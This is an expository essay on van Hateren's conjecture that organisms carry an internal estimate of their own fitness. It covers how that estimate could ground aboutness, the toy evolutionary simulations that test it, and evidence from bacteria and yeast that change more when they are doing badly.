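# How an organism's internal estimate of its own fitness can be about the world, and why that link is hard to break

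## What aboutness, fitness and estimation mean here

Aboutness, which philosophers call intentionality, is the property of being directed at something else. A thought about rain has this property, as does a fear of snakes. Rain itself wets the ground but isn't about the ground. Most discussions of aboutness start from human thought and language. *A Unifying Theory of Biological Function* (van Hateren, 2017) starts instead with a conjectured process inside every living organism that estimates the organism's own chances of surviving and reproducing. One of its examples is a bacterium that senses glucose around it and monitors its own nutritional state.

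*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium of the mammalian gut, does both. A receptor protein responds to glucose outside the cell. The proteins that bring sugar in provide a second signal, because they carry phosphate groups when no sugar is arriving and lose some of them as sugar enters. The cell also has a chemical sign of its own condition, a small molecule called cyclic AMP. *Cyclic-AMP and bacterial cyclic-AMP receptor proteins revisited* (Green, Stapleton and colleagues, 2014) reports that the concentration of cyclic AMP rises roughly tenfold when glucose falls from plenty to a trace, and that this rise changes the activity of several hundred genes. Biologists long took the rise as a sign that glucose was missing. But it begins while the uptake proteins are still working at full capacity, so some now suspect that cyclic AMP tracks the cell's energy reserves instead.

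Being caused by glucose is not enough to make any of these inner states *about* glucose, just as rust is caused by rain but is not about rain. The cause also does not always single out the right object. Somavanshi, Ghosh and Sourjik (2016), in *Sugar Influx Sensing by the Phosphotransferase System of Escherichia coli*, replaced glucose with matching amounts of two other sugars and found that the uptake signal stayed the same. The signal follows the total inflow of sugar, whatever the sugar, and a few other nutrients such as glycerol shift it too. If the signal is about whatever causes it, then it is about all of these sugars and nutrients. Van Hateren (2015), in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized in Artificial Agents*, makes the general point about robots that wiring an internal variable to a sensor connects it to the world but does not by itself make it represent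 anything.

### Why aboutness is puzzling

A philosophical naturalist wants to explain everything by ordinary physical processes and what arises from them. Aboutness is hard to explain this way because it behaves so unlike an ordinary physical relation. It runs only one way, since a thought can be about Everest without Everest being about the thought, whereas if one stone lies two metres from another, the second also lies two metres from the first.

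It can also be mistaken. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* is attracted to some chemicals it cannot metabolise and not to others that it metabolises extensively, as *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) summarises. *Chemotaxis Toward Sugars in Escherichia coli* (Adler, Hazelbauer and Dahl, 1973) reports that several chemical relatives of glucose were among the strongest attractants in a range of sugars and sugar derivatives. A cell that swims towards a sugar it cannot use seems to have made a mistake. But a purely chemical description of what the receptor binds includes no standard that the cell could fail to meet, so a naturalist who calls this an error has to explain where the standard comes from.

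The standard might have something to do with benefit to the organism, since a sugar look-alike can harm a cell that takes it up. *The glucose uptake inhibitor SgrS is induced by D-serine* describes a test with a synthetic relative of glucose that the cell cannot metabolise. When it was present, mutants without one protective gene formed much smaller colonies because they could not tolerate the metabolic stress. Egbert and colleagues note that another bacterium, *Azospirillum brasilense*, ignores unusable look-alikes of the chemicals that attract it, because its swimming depends on what a chemical does for its metabolism. There is evidence that swimming in *E. coli* also depends on this to some extent.

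The remaining oddity is that a state can be about something that does not exist, as when people think about unicorns. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano took this to be a mark of the mental, since a physical relation, such as being two metres apart, can hold only between things that exist.

Tracking theories, one of the two main families of theories that explain aboutness in natural terms, hold that a state is about whatever it is causally or statistically tied to. A bacterial signal is about glucose, for example, if it reliably occurs with glucose. These theories have trouble with absent objects and with error. If a molecule that mimics glucose also triggers the signal, then the signal is tied to the mimic too, and the theory can't easily count that response as a mistake.

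According to teleosemantics, a state's content depends on what the state, or the mechanism that uses it, was selected to do. A signal in a cell could then be about glucose because such signals helped the cell's ancestors find glucose, even if the signal now sometimes misleads the cell.

Like teleosemantics, van Hateren's proposal takes the standard from natural selection. But it bases that standard on the organism's present prospects, so the proposal depends heavily on what "fitness" means.

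### Fitness

Natural selection requires only that organisms differ, that they pass some of their differences to their offspring, and that in a given environment some forms leave more offspring than others. Those forms then become more common. The process is powerful because reproduction multiplies. If the members of one type leave on average f offspring per lifetime, n of them become n × f after one lifetime and n × fᵏ after k lifetimes. With f at 1.1, a thousand organisms become about 6,700 in twenty lifetimes; with f at 0.9, about 120 remain. Growth cannot last, because food and space run short as numbers rise, and f falls for every type. Types whose f drops below 1 then dwindle while others hold steady or grow. The process involves no foresight, and the changes it acts on are random.

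Biologists use "fitness" in several senses, and the argument fails if they are confused. Here it means an individual organism's present tendency to survive and reproduce, written f. This is a propensity, so an organism has it whether or not it goes on to survive and reproduce, just as a glass is fragile even if it never breaks. Fitness in this sense also changes from moment to moment. In van Hateren's account, it falls when food is scarce or an organ fails, recovers when conditions improve, and reaches zero at death.

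In van Hateren's version, fitness is an expected rate of reproduction, and the number of offspring an organism actually leaves is one random outcome of that rate over its lifetime. For example, two identical bacteria in the same drop of sugar water have equal prospects. If a pipette happens to remove one and kill it, the survivor may found a colony while the other leaves nothing, even though their prospects were the same just before the accident. Field biologists often measure fitness by counting offspring, which is sensible, but the count is available only afterwards and depends partly on luck.

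The fitness of a trait is also different from f. Biologists may call a glucose receptor fit, meaning roughly that bacteria with the receptor do better on average than bacteria without it, which is a fact about a population. A particular bacterium with an excellent receptor still has low f if it is stranded where there is no sugar.

The fitness process, F, is everything that together produces f. For the bacterium, F includes the glucose outside, the state of its uptake machinery, the temperature, any antibiotic in the water and the number of competitors, all acting together. F is far too complicated for any organism to copy in full.

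### Estimators and the weather

The other terms come from statistics. Suppose a forester wants to know the average height of the trees in a forest, measures fifty of them and gets a mean of 14 metres. The procedure of sampling and averaging is the *estimator*. The figure of 14 metres is the *estimate*. The true average over the whole forest, which nobody has measured, is the *estimated quantity*. A poor sample gives a poor estimate, but it is still an estimate of the forest's average height and of nothing else. This appeals to anyone who wants an account of aboutness in which an estimate can be wrong and still be about the same thing.

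Van Hateren conjectures that organisms contain an estimator of their own fitness. The estimator is an internal process, X, whose output, x, is an estimate of the organism's fitness, f. *A mechanism that realizes strong emergence* (van Hateren, 2021) compares X, x and f with the weather and a computer simulation of it to explain how the three are related.

| In the weather | In the organism |
|---|---|
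| The weather itself | F, the fitness process |
| The temperature at one place | f, the organism's fitness |
| A computer simulation of the weather | X, the estimator |
| The temperature the simulation gives for that place | x, the fitness estimate |
| How closely the two temperatures agree, including how they change over time | C, the accuracy of x |

x only has to rise and fall roughly as fitness does. It is not itself a kind of fitness, just as a simulation of a storm is not wet. A crude simulation can still be useful, and an unchanged one can get worse if a changing climate undermines its assumptions. An organism's estimate could likewise lose accuracy when its surroundings change, even if X stays the same.

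x differs from a weather simulation in two ways. First, a better forecast does not change the weather. A better x does not change f directly either, but it is supposed to raise the organism's fitness over time, through a feedback on random change. Second, and more important to a philosopher, people build and read weather simulations, so one could say that a simulation is about the weather only because we take it to be. If x also needed an interpreter, the explanation would be circular, because interpreting is itself a case of aboutness. So x has to count as an estimator because of what it does in the organism and how selection acts on it.

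Van Hateren takes both X and x to be distributed through the organism, as a network of nerve cells can hold a value that no single cell contains. In a bacterium, X would consist of chemical processes that already sense and regulate, while in an animal with a brain, much of it would be neural. Some parts of X, called its *components*, would stand for parts of F. The sugar and energy signals of *E. coli* look like possible components. But Green and colleagues describe a molecule that regulates genes, and a cell can regulate its genes without combining its signals into an overall estimate of its own fitness.

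### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Organisms estimate their own fitness. An internal process X combines signs of the organism's condition and surroundings into a value x that approximates f.
2. The estimate steers random change. When x is low, the organism or its line of descendants undergoes more random change, and when x is high it undergoes less.
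3. Selection keeps the estimate close to fitness. The steering pays only if x roughly matches f, so organisms whose estimates match badly tend to lose out to organisms whose estimates match better.
4. The estimate is therefore about the organism's real fitness, and its components are about the real factors that produce that fitness, such as food or danger.

The steps depend on one another. Step 2 is needed because if x steered nothing, it would make no difference to the organism whether x matched f, and selection could not act on the match. Step 4 is a different kind of claim from the earlier steps, which describe what organisms and populations do and can be modeled or looked for in the laboratory. It says that a match selection maintains in this way amounts to aboutness, and someone could accept all the biology and still reject that.

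If the argument works, it provides a standard for the bacterium's mistakes that doesn't depend on an observer. A sugar that the cell cannot use does not improve its prospects, so if that sugar raises x, then x is too high and the component that registers food has gone wrong. The argument might also correct our first guess about what a signal is about. The uptake signal that Somavanshi and colleagues studied, which we described as being about glucose, would most plausibly be about incoming sugar in general, if it feeds into x at all.

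Van Hateren, who works at the University of Groningen, turned to these questions after three decades of research on vision in blowflies and primates, according to the author's own list, *Publications by Hans van Hateren*. The first version of the theory, *Active causation and the origin of meaning* (a 2013 manuscript that appeared in a journal in 2015), describes organisms that use their own estimate of their fitness to adjust their mutation rate. *A New Criterion for Demarcating Life from Non-Life* (2014) uses the same idea to test what counts as alive. Papers on symbols, biological function and causation followed, and the series ends with a 2022 book manuscript, *The estimator theory of life and mind*, which extends the idea to agency, language and consciousness. Some of the early papers write f_true and f_est for what later ones write as f and x.

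Nobody has yet found X. Van Hateren says its existence is a conjecture without direct evidence, and in 2021 still described the process as one that no one had identified empirically. This is compatible with the 2013 manuscript, where van Hateren calls the control of mutation rates a general feature of cells, because the two claims differ in scope. Biologists have seen cells under stress mutate more, but the claim that an estimate of the cell's overall fitness drives the increase goes much further.

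X is worth taking seriously in the meantime because it would need few new parts. Organisms already monitor food, damage and threats, and they already limit random variation, for example with enzymes that proofread and repair DNA. X would only have to connect the two. It could therefore evolve, and perhaps is even likely to, but it would be hard to test because it would share its circuits with ordinary control systems. Its only output would be a change in the amount of randomness, which is hard to pick out in a living cell. Van Hateren concludes that experimenters are unlikely to find X by chance and would have to know beforehand what to look for.

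## How an internal estimate of fitness can raise fitness

Running X would use up some of an organism's energy and materials, so X could only evolve if its benefits made up for the loss. It is not obvious how X could help, because it only changes how much random change the organism or its descendants undergo. That does not find food or repair damage, and most random changes to a working organism do harm. The explanation involves two feedback loops and how they interact.

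### The two loops

The reproductive loop is ordinary natural selection. Organisms of different forms enter each round, and the fitter forms make up a larger share of those entering the next. In the simplest version, the typical difference between parents and offspring stays the same, however well or badly a particular organism is doing.

In the estimate-driven loop, a low value of x, the organism's estimate of its own fitness, raises R, the rate of random change, and a high x lowers it. The random changes alter the organism's form, which raises or lowers its fitness, f, and the next x reflects that shift. Van Hateren (2015), in *Intrinsic estimates of fitness affect the causal structure of evolutionary change*, argues that control of the mutation rate adds this kind of loop to natural selection, and that whatever drives the randomness in the loop must count as the organism's implicit estimate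 of its own fitness.

The loop can run on two timescales. Over generations, x affects mutation and other sources of hereditary variation, and so changes a line of descendants. Within a lifetime, x affects behaviour, a term van Hateren uses broadly to include learning, development and even the internal adjustments of a plant or a single cell.

### Why x sets the amount of change and not its direction

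Organisms already have effective responses to many of their problems. If a chemical interferes with the haemoglobin in an animal's blood, control circuits detect the drop in oxygen and adjust the animal's breathing. Past selection favoured this response because it helps, so the animal does not need to estimate its fitness to use it, and trying random changes instead would be wasteful.

But if the adjustment is not enough, van Hateren suggests, the shortage of oxygen also lowers x, and the animal's behaviour becomes more variable in general. The animal may then find by chance a less strenuous way of living for which the reduced oxygen is enough. If it does, x rises again, variability falls, and the animal keeps its new habits. The extra variation can help without affecting the blood or the lungs, where the trouble began.

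At this second stage the animal has no information about which direction of change would help, but it does have grounds for choosing how much to change. *A theory of consciousness* (van Hateren, 2018) explains why. When f is high, the organism is doing well and has little reason to change. When f is low, staying the same probably means death, so a random change can do less harm and might help. The value of x therefore affects the variance of the random changes (how widely they scatter) and leaves their average at zero.

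### Two ways for forms to cluster

Undirected changes can bring organisms to good forms, and a comparison with diffusion helps explain how. Ink spreads through still water because collisions knock its molecules about at random. Every possible form of an organism can be thought of as a place, and every small random change as a step to a neighbouring place. The organism drifts among these places much as ink drifts through water, except that its speed depends on where it is. It soon moves on from places where R is large and lingers where R is small.

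Suppose there are only two forms, A and B, and each change turns one into the other. Organisms keep form A for ten days on average and form B for one. In the long run, an organism spends ten of every eleven days in form A, so at any moment about 91% of a large population has that form. Nothing steered any organism towards it. This clustering does not depend on reproduction. It would happen at any form with a small R, even a useless one, as van Hateren showed in a simulation with a goal irrelevant to fitness.

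Reproduction causes a separate clustering, because forms with high f multiply. It reinforces the clustering caused by differences in R only if R is small where f is large and large where f is small. If the reverse were true, organisms would stay longest in the forms where they die out and quickly leave those where they would thrive. An organism can't observe f directly, but it can let x control R, and the two clusterings then coincide to the extent that x resembles f. The estimate x also has to follow f over time, since a form that suits this year's conditions may not suit next year's.

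Gorban and Çabukoğlu (2018), in *Basic Model of Purposeful Kinesis*, model a similar arrangement for animals moving through real space. The animals wander faster where their local rate of reproduction is low and slower where it is high. *Mobility cost and degenerated diffusion in kinesis models* (2018) summarises the principle as "let well enough alone". Moving this way can help a population exploit patches of food and cope with periodic fluctuations, but it can also delay the spread of a species subject to the Allee effect, in which members reproduce poorly when there are too few of them. Gorban and Çabukoğlu use the present, local rate because a long-run average would require knowledge of the future, and they warn that doing well by the local measure can worsen long-term results. The warning should also apply to x, which estimates present prospects.

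### The 2015 model

Van Hateren tested the idea with a toy model in *Active causation and the origin of meaning*. The model reduces an organism's heredity to one number, h, and the state of the environment to another, E, on the same scale. Van Hateren (2015), in *Extensive fitness and human cooperation*, suggests reading h as an animal's inherited body weight and E as the weight that would suit present conditions. E varies unpredictably, with slow drifts that last for many lifetimes and fast swings within a single one. We can think of this variation as the environmental change that remains after organisms have made every adjustment they could foresee.

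The first equation describes how the population changes:

τ dn/dt = Λ ∗ (f n) − n

Here n is the number of organisms of type h at time t, and dn/dt is its rate of change. τ is the typical lifetime, 100 time steps in the simulations. The term f n is the number of births per lifetime, and the final n is the number of deaths. Λ is a bell curve with standard deviation λ, and ∗ is convolution, which uses this curve to spread each type's offspring over the neighbouring types. λ is the typical size of the random step from parent to offspring, and it represents R in the model. Without mutation the equation becomes τ dn/dt = (f − 1)n, so a type grows in number when its f is above 1 and shrinks when its f is below 1.

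The second equation gives the fitness of each type:

f = f_max exp(−(h − E)²/2σ²) exp(−N/K)

The expression exp(−y) equals 1 when y is zero and shrinks towards zero as y grows. The highest possible fitness, f_max, is 3. The middle factor lowers f as the mismatch between h and E grows, and σ = 5 sets how much mismatch an organism can tolerate. N is the total number of organisms, and K = 10,000 sets how strongly crowding lowers fitness. A perfectly matched organism leaves an average of three offspring per lifetime in an almost empty world, but only about one, just enough to replace itself, when N reaches about 1.1 times K.

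The third equation closes the estimate-driven loop:

λ = 2.0 × 1.8/(x + 0.1)

The value 2.0 is a step size that works well when λ is constant, and the rest of the formula scales it up or down. The 0.1 prevents λ from growing without limit as x approaches zero. Van Hateren found these constants by trial and did not look for better ones. In the main simulations x equals f exactly, so they test how a perfect estimate would affect an organism, but not how the organism could obtain one.

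If N is half of K, the crowding factor is exp(−0.5), or about 0.607. A perfectly matched organism has f = 3 × 0.607 ≈ 1.82, which gives λ = 3.6/1.92 ≈ 1.9. For an organism 10 units away from E, the mismatch factor is exp(−100/50) ≈ 0.135, so f ≈ 0.25 and λ = 3.6/0.35 ≈ 10.4.

| Distance between h and E | f (and x) | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 10.4 |

### Why the gamble needs exponential growth

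At this level of crowding, f is above 1 for organisms within about 5.5 units of E. A thousand organisms stranded 10 units from E, with f at 0.25, leave only about 246 offspring. If λ is 10.4, about 26% of these offspring, or 65, land within the zone where f is above 1. If λ stays at 2, only about 1.2%, or three, land there, and most of those are at the edge of the zone, where they barely replace themselves. The 65 have an average f of about 1.5. If we ignore further mutation and changes in crowding, their descendants number a thousand again after five or six lifetimes.

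A matched organism would do worse if it took such large steps. With λ at 1.9, more than 99% of its offspring stay within the good zone, but with λ at 10.4, only about 40% would.

Most offspring land badly, even those of the stranded organisms. Because the steps have no preferred direction, the offspring's average h equals their parent's whatever λ is, and a larger λ only scatters them more widely. Scattering helps only if the successes gain more than the failures lose, which exponential growth ensures. In the model, a type with constant fitness f multiplies by exp(f − 1) in each lifetime, so two organisms with f = 1 have two descendants after ten lifetimes, on average. If one instead has f = 0.5 and the other f = 1.5, their average fitness is still 1, but after ten lifetimes the first has practically no descendants and the second has about 148.

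The gain and the loss in this example would cancel if each unit of fitness added a fixed number of descendants. *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized* (van Hateren, 2015) concludes that a mechanism that works only through variance needs a strong nonlinearity to drive it, and that self-reproduction provides one. Nearly all variants die out, but the few that succeed multiply fast enough to prevent extinction.

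### The competitions

To test whether the mechanism could evolve, van Hateren made 100 pairs of populations compete. In each pair, one population followed the formula for λ and the other kept λ constant, at values ranging from 0.5 to 3.5 across the pairs. Both started at equal size in the same changing environment, and N counted the members of both, so each population's growth lowered the other's fitness. After both 300 and 600 lifetimes, the population that followed the formula was larger in every pair. The ratio of their sizes fluctuated, but the population with constant λ gradually moved towards extinction.

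The range of constant values matters because a population with a modulated λ could easily beat one with a badly chosen constant λ. If λ is too small, the population can't keep up with fast changes in E, and if it is too large, the offspring of well-matched organisms scatter away from the types that suit the environment. Van Hateren found that a constant λ of about 2 was close to the best compromise. The competitions included values around 2, but the 100 pairs were spread over the whole range, so only a few tested any particular part of it.

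A further simulation followed individual lines of descent, with whole numbers of offspring and random lifetimes. For each line, van Hateren compared how probable its steps were under a modulated λ and under a constant one. The ratio of the two probabilities typically became very large over many steps, rising fastest when fitness was low. According to the paper's formula, if the alternative is a constant λ of 2, a step taken at λ = 10.4 adds on average about 11 to the natural logarithm of the ratio, equivalent to multiplying the ratio by tens of thousands, while a step taken at λ = 1.9 adds almost nothing. So x strongly affects the path of a lineage even though every step is random.

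### Behaviour and planning

Heredity changes too slowly to follow the fast swings in E. The second version of the model therefore adds behaviour, b, which can change within a lifetime. Fitness now depends on the distance between h + b and E. In the body weight example, b would be the weight an animal gains or loses by eating more or less. A behaviour typically lasts 4 time steps, compared with 100 for a lifetime. Heredity still matters because b can't go beyond 10 units in either direction.

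The size of the random steps in behaviour follows a similar formula, 0.5 × 1.8/(x + 0.1). It gives about 0.47 for an organism with a fitness of 1.82 and about 2.6 for one with a fitness of 0.25. Van Hateren again ran 100 competitions. Both populations modulated their hereditary steps. One also modulated its behavioural steps, while the other kept them constant at a value between 0.01 and 0.6. The population that modulated both was ahead in all cases, this time after 30 and 60 lifetimes. This result is less complete than the one for heredity, because no competition used a constant above 0.6, and the modulated steps are larger than that whenever x is below 1.4.

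Behaviours don't multiply as organisms do, so the argument from exponential growth needs some adjustment for them. Van Hateren replies that behaviour depends on the *expectation* of growth. An animal with an f near zero has few expected offspring to lose by trying something else, and a behaviour that raises f above 1 gives it the prospect of a growing line of descendants. The benefit is an average over many such attempts, and many of the animals will still die.

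In the third version, organisms with advanced nervous systems try out possible behaviours internally before they act. X estimates each plan's fitness, and a low estimate leads to larger random changes in the plans. Plans typically last one time step, so the search can run faster than behaviour, and the animal can drop a bad plan without suffering its consequences. After 20 and 40 lifetimes, populations that modulated the variability of their plans again outperformed those that did not. But this version assumes more than the others, because an organism must correctly estimate the results of actions it has not taken, and the simulations simply supply the correct estimates.

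### What happens when the estimate is wrong

Van Hateren also repeated the hereditary competitions with deliberate errors in x. Some runs calculated x using a value of f_max or σ that was 10% too high or too low. Others used a distance between h and E that was off by one unit. The results resembled those with a perfect estimate.

These errors are mild. With f_max 10% too high, λ for the organism 10 units away falls from 10.4 to 9.7. With σ 10% too low, λ rises to about 14. Either way, the distant organism still takes much larger steps than the matched one, because x still rises and falls with f. The runs show that the mechanism still works when x is somewhat inaccurate. They do not test an estimate that fluctuates at random or leaves out an important cause of fitness.

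In *Errors in mutagenesis and the benefit of cell-to-cell signalling*, Dellus-Gur, Ram and Hadany (2017) studied random errors in a separate model of microbes that mutate more under stress. Each microbe carries either a well-adapted version of a gene or a version that lowers its fitness by 3%. Carriers of the worse version count as stressed and raise their mutation rate by a fixed factor, such as 10 or 100. But a certain share fail to, and the same share of the well-adapted microbes raise their rate by mistake.

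When microbes made no errors in estimating their own fitness, populations that raised their mutation rate under stress adapted faster than populations with a constant low rate, and had higher average fitness once they had adapted. Errors hardly slowed their adaptation, but frequent errors made their average fitness after adapting lower than that of the constant-rate populations, because well-adapted microbes mutated needlessly. The difference was only around one part in a million, but the constant-rate populations could win in direct competition when errors were common and the environment changed slowly.

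Dellus-Gur and colleagues found that pooling information made errors much less harmful. In this version, a microbe raises its mutation rate fully only if its own stress response is active and chemical signals from its neighbours indicate that the whole population is doing badly. Such populations outcompeted those with a constant low mutation rate under all the conditions tested. An internal fitness estimate (van Hateren's x) based on signals from many organisms could therefore be more reliable than one based on a single organism's readings, at least when the organisms face the same problem.

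### The limits of one dimension

The 2015 model makes random search easier than it would be for a real organism. All its mutations move h along a single line, so a mutation has an even chance of moving a mismatched organism's offspring in the right direction. Suppose instead that an organism had to match its surroundings in three traits, which is still far fewer than real organisms have, and that fitness still fell off with overall distance. For an organism 10 units away, the chance that a random step with λ = 10.4 in each trait lands in the good zone drops from 26% to about 2%. That is still about four times the chance with λ = 2, compared with more than twenty times in one dimension.

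Organisms might reduce the problem by varying some traits more than others. Van Hateren notes that the one-dimensional model leaves out this step, in which a single value of x must produce suitable amounts of variation in many traits. Designing such a system from first principles would be extremely difficult, but van Hateren sees no reason it could not evolve. The simulations don't test whether it could, because their organisms have only one trait to vary.

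In the model, mutations are also never lethal in all environments. A mutation may leave an organism with very low fitness, but a later mutation or a change in E can rescue its descendants. (The simulation does remove organisms whose h falls outside the range it covers.) In a real organism, some mutations destroy something essential, and raising the mutation rate produces more of them. Dellus-Gur and colleagues included mutations that always kill, and made them three times as frequent as beneficial ones. Raising the mutation rate under stress could still win, so lethal mutations alone are not enough to make the strategy fail. But their model has only two viable versions of one gene, and a single mutation can turn the worse into the better.

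Population size matters too. Van Hateren treats n as a continuous quantity, which in effect makes the population infinite, so even a tiny fraction of an organism can survive at a good value of h and the population can grow back from it. If only twenty organisms were stranded 10 units from E, they would leave on average 1.3 well-placed offspring, and more than a quarter of the time they would leave none. The simulations also assume that running X does not itself lower fitness. A real estimator would have to raise fitness by more than the sensing and processing it needs would lower it, and the competitions do not show how large that reduction could be before the advantage disappeared.

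## Whether real organisms change more when they are doing badly

The simulations show only that organisms with a fairly accurate x would do well in a simplified world. Nobody has observed X itself, so the case for it in real organisms depends on indirect evidence. In *Active causation and the origin of meaning*, van Hateren names only one source of direct support, the molecular processes that regulate mutation rates in cells.

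Van Hateren points out that X would be easy to miss because it would change only the scatter in what an organism does. Biologists usually look for the average response to stress, such as switching to another nutrient, and treat the scatter as a nuisance.

Good evidence that organisms change more when their internal estimate of their own fitness is low would have to show that many unrelated signs of trouble and success feed into one internal value, and that this value sets the amount of random change. Most of the known examples have only one of these features.

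### Bacteria that mutate more when they grow slowly

When *E. coli* cells run out of food and stop growing, their DNA copying becomes less accurate. They can make more of DNA polymerase IV, an enzyme that copies DNA with many errors, and they make less of some proteins that repair mismatches in new DNA. *Regulation of the Expression of nucS* reports that levels of one of these repair proteins, MutS, fall about fourfold, and levels of another, MutH, fall about twofold.

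Other kinds of slow growth have a similar effect. *Growth rate-dependent mutations and phenotypic switching facilitate rapid adaptation* (Grishechkin and Karin, 2026) summarises experiments in which *E. coli* mutated more after exposure to antibiotics or when short of particular nutrients. If a mutation then let a strain grow fast again, the strain's mutation rate usually fell back to a low baseline. The estimate-driven loop should produce the same observable pattern.

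Much of the effect depends on RpoS, a protein that changes the activity of many genes when growth slows. A small signalling molecule, (p)ppGpp, helps RpoS accumulate and also helps control the growth rate. RpoS is linked to both of the changes that make copying less accurate. Several kinds of trouble therefore affect mutation through the same protein, which makes RpoS the best bacterial candidate for a part of X. But RpoS seems to track slow growth, and growth is only part of fitness. A cell growing slowly in a safe place may have better prospects than one growing fast just before a lethal dose of antibiotic. Also, if the cell combines good and bad signs into an overall estimate, the good ones should be able to cancel the bad ones, but the experiments don't show this.

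The SOS response, a different route to mutation, depends on a single cue. *Phenotypic plasticity trade-offs in an age-structured model of bacterial growth under stress* describes how it works in *E. coli* exposed to a low dose of ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic that damages DNA. Breaks in the chromosome trigger the response, and more damage makes it stronger. Genetically identical cells still differ widely in how strongly they respond, and a single cell can alternate between periods of strong response and apparent inactivity. Some of the repair enzymes involved make errors, which cause mutations. Broken DNA lowers a cell's fitness, but detecting it isn't the same as estimating fitness, which also depends on many other things.

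Even this route is uncertain in some species. *The Role of the SOS Response in the Adaptation of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* reviews two studies with conflicting results. In one, bacteria still mutated more under ciprofloxacin after the experimenters deleted the genes for several error-prone polymerases. Disabling *recA*, which normally sets off the SOS response, didn't change this either. The other study used higher antibiotic concentrations and found that mutation depended strongly on the SOS response.

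Mutation rates are also hard to measure. The standard method, the fluctuation test, starts many cultures from a few cells each and infers the rate from how many resistant mutants each culture ends up containing. *The tradeoffs between persistence and mutation rates at sub-inhibitory antibiotic concentrations* includes a simulation of how much these estimates vary by chance. Five runs of twenty cultures each, all with the same true rate, gave estimates from 2.20 to 3.44 mutations per billion. An experiment of that size could therefore show a 50% rise even if the true rate had not changed.

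Some bacteria have a high mutation rate all the time because a repair gene is broken. Such a "mutator" can become common if it happens to produce a very useful mutation and spreads along with it. Van Hateren does not count this as support for the theory. Natural selection sets a mutator's mutation rate according to which lineages have already succeeded, whereas X would adjust the rate during an organism's life according to its present prospects.

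### A gene circuit that settles down when the cell grows

Cells can also vary without mutating, because the activity of their genes fluctuates at random. Kashiwagi, Urabe and colleagues (2006), in *Adaptive Response of a Gene Network to Environmental Changes*, tested whether such fluctuations could lead *E. coli* to a useful state without a dedicated signal. They built an artificial switch from two groups of genes that shut each other off. One group makes a green protein and an enzyme that produces glutamine, a nutrient this strain could not otherwise make. The other makes a red protein and an enzyme that protects the cell from the drug trimethoprim.

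The researchers began with cells in which both groups of genes were weakly active, and moved them to a medium that either lacked glutamine or contained trimethoprim. They also added another drug that slows growth, which makes the switch settle firmly on one side. In a medium where the cells needed neither enzyme, they went to either side at random. In the other two media, the population moved towards the side that made the enzyme it needed.

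Most of the early shift came from cells that changed state, before the population had grown much. Between half an hour and two hours after the move to the medium without glutamine, the number of cells per litre on the useful side rose by 15 million, while the number on the other side fell by 12 million. Natural selection could also produce such a shift if cells switched at random and only those that reached the useful side multiplied. Faster growth of the well-adapted cells did contribute later, and Kashiwagi and colleagues could not say how much each process mattered overall.

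The cell might also have some natural pathway that detects a lack of glutamine and happens to act on the switch. To check this, the researchers swapped the two enzymes' genes and left the rest of the switch alone. The cells now turned on the opposite side of the switch in each medium, so their choice depended on which enzyme helped them and not on the DNA that controlled that enzyme.

Kashiwagi and colleagues explain the result with a model of the general form

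dx/dt = f(x, A) + η

Here x is the activity of the genes, not van Hateren's fitness estimate. A is the cell's overall metabolic activity, f is the regulated production and removal of gene products, and η is random noise. In a thriving cell, A is large, which makes f large compared with η, so the switch stays in its current state. In a starving cell, f shrinks and the noise dominates, so the switch changes at random until it reaches a state in which the cell can grow. The measurements fit this explanation. As the cells adapted, the spread of states narrowed by 57% in the medium without glutamine and by 72% in the medium with trimethoprim.

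This looks much like the estimate-driven loop, since a cell's state is less stable the worse the cell is doing. But the noise in the model stays the same size, and only the regulation weakens. The model also contains no estimate, because A is the cell's actual activity. Van Hateren has argued that whatever drives the randomness in such a loop must count as an implicit estimate of fitness, and on that reading A might qualify. That seems too generous, because a system can fluctuate more when it is doing badly without estimating anything, as a candle flame does when it burns low.

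The experiment does make it easier to imagine X evolving. The switch was new to these cells, so selection had not tuned it to respond to starvation, and a rough version of the loop appeared anyway. It is less clear how often natural gene networks could work this way. The mechanism needs a network with several stable states. *A Generic Mechanism for Adaptive Growth Rate Regulation*, a 2008 model that extends the idea to much larger networks, acknowledges that there was little evidence at the time for such states in real cells.

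### Yeast that searches for a useful level of gene activity

Freddolino, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic tuning of gene expression enables cellular adaptation*, come closer to a value that sums up the condition of a whole cell. They propose that yeast broadcasts a signal of its overall health to all its genes, and that each gene uses the signal to find its own best level of activity. Their rule for a single gene is

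ΔEₜ = k · sgn(ΔFₜ × ΔEₜ₋₁) + η

ΔEₜ₋₁ is the last change in the gene's activity and ΔFₜ is the change in the cell's health. sgn is +1 if the product of these two changes is positive and −1 if it is negative. If the gene became more active and the cell's health improved, the gene's activity increases by a further step of size k. If health declined, the gene reverses direction. The term η adds a random step each time, so the search never gets stuck at the start. In a simulation of 1,000 genes that all followed this rule at once, each gene came close to its best level, although every gene received the same signal.

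To look for the process in living cells, Freddolino and colleagues took a yeast strain that lacked URA3, a gene that cells need when their food contains no uracil. They put the gene back under the control of a weak artificial stretch of DNA from which they had removed every recognisable binding site for yeast's regulatory proteins, so the cell had no known way to turn the gene up when it needed to. They then moved the cells to food without uracil and added a drug that blocks the URA3 enzyme, so the cells could grow only if the gene was highly active.

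Most cells stopped growing, but over days and weeks about one in a thousand began to grow and form a colony. The proportion ranged from one in ten to one in 100,000 with other control sequences. The same cells also carried a second, useless gene under the same artificial control. URA3 became more active than the useless gene, so the cells had not simply increased the activity of every gene with that control sequence.

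Mutation could not explain most of these recoveries. When the cells were put back on food with uracil, they gradually lost the ability to recover quickly, whereas a mutation would have lasted. The researchers also sequenced the DNA of eight recovered populations. Five had no mutations near URA3, two had mutations in only a minority of cells, and one had an extra copy of the gene, which could account for its growth. High initial URA3 activity did not explain survival either, because cells selected for the highest activity formed colonies at about the same rate as the rest.

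Something inside the cell does seem to reinforce helpful changes. URA3 activity kept rising in lines of cells that had already begun to divide, as the proposed rule predicts. The gene GCN5 encodes an enzyme that chemically modifies the proteins DNA winds around. Deleting it made recovered colonies 100 to 1,000 times rarer, while survival fell only about tenfold.

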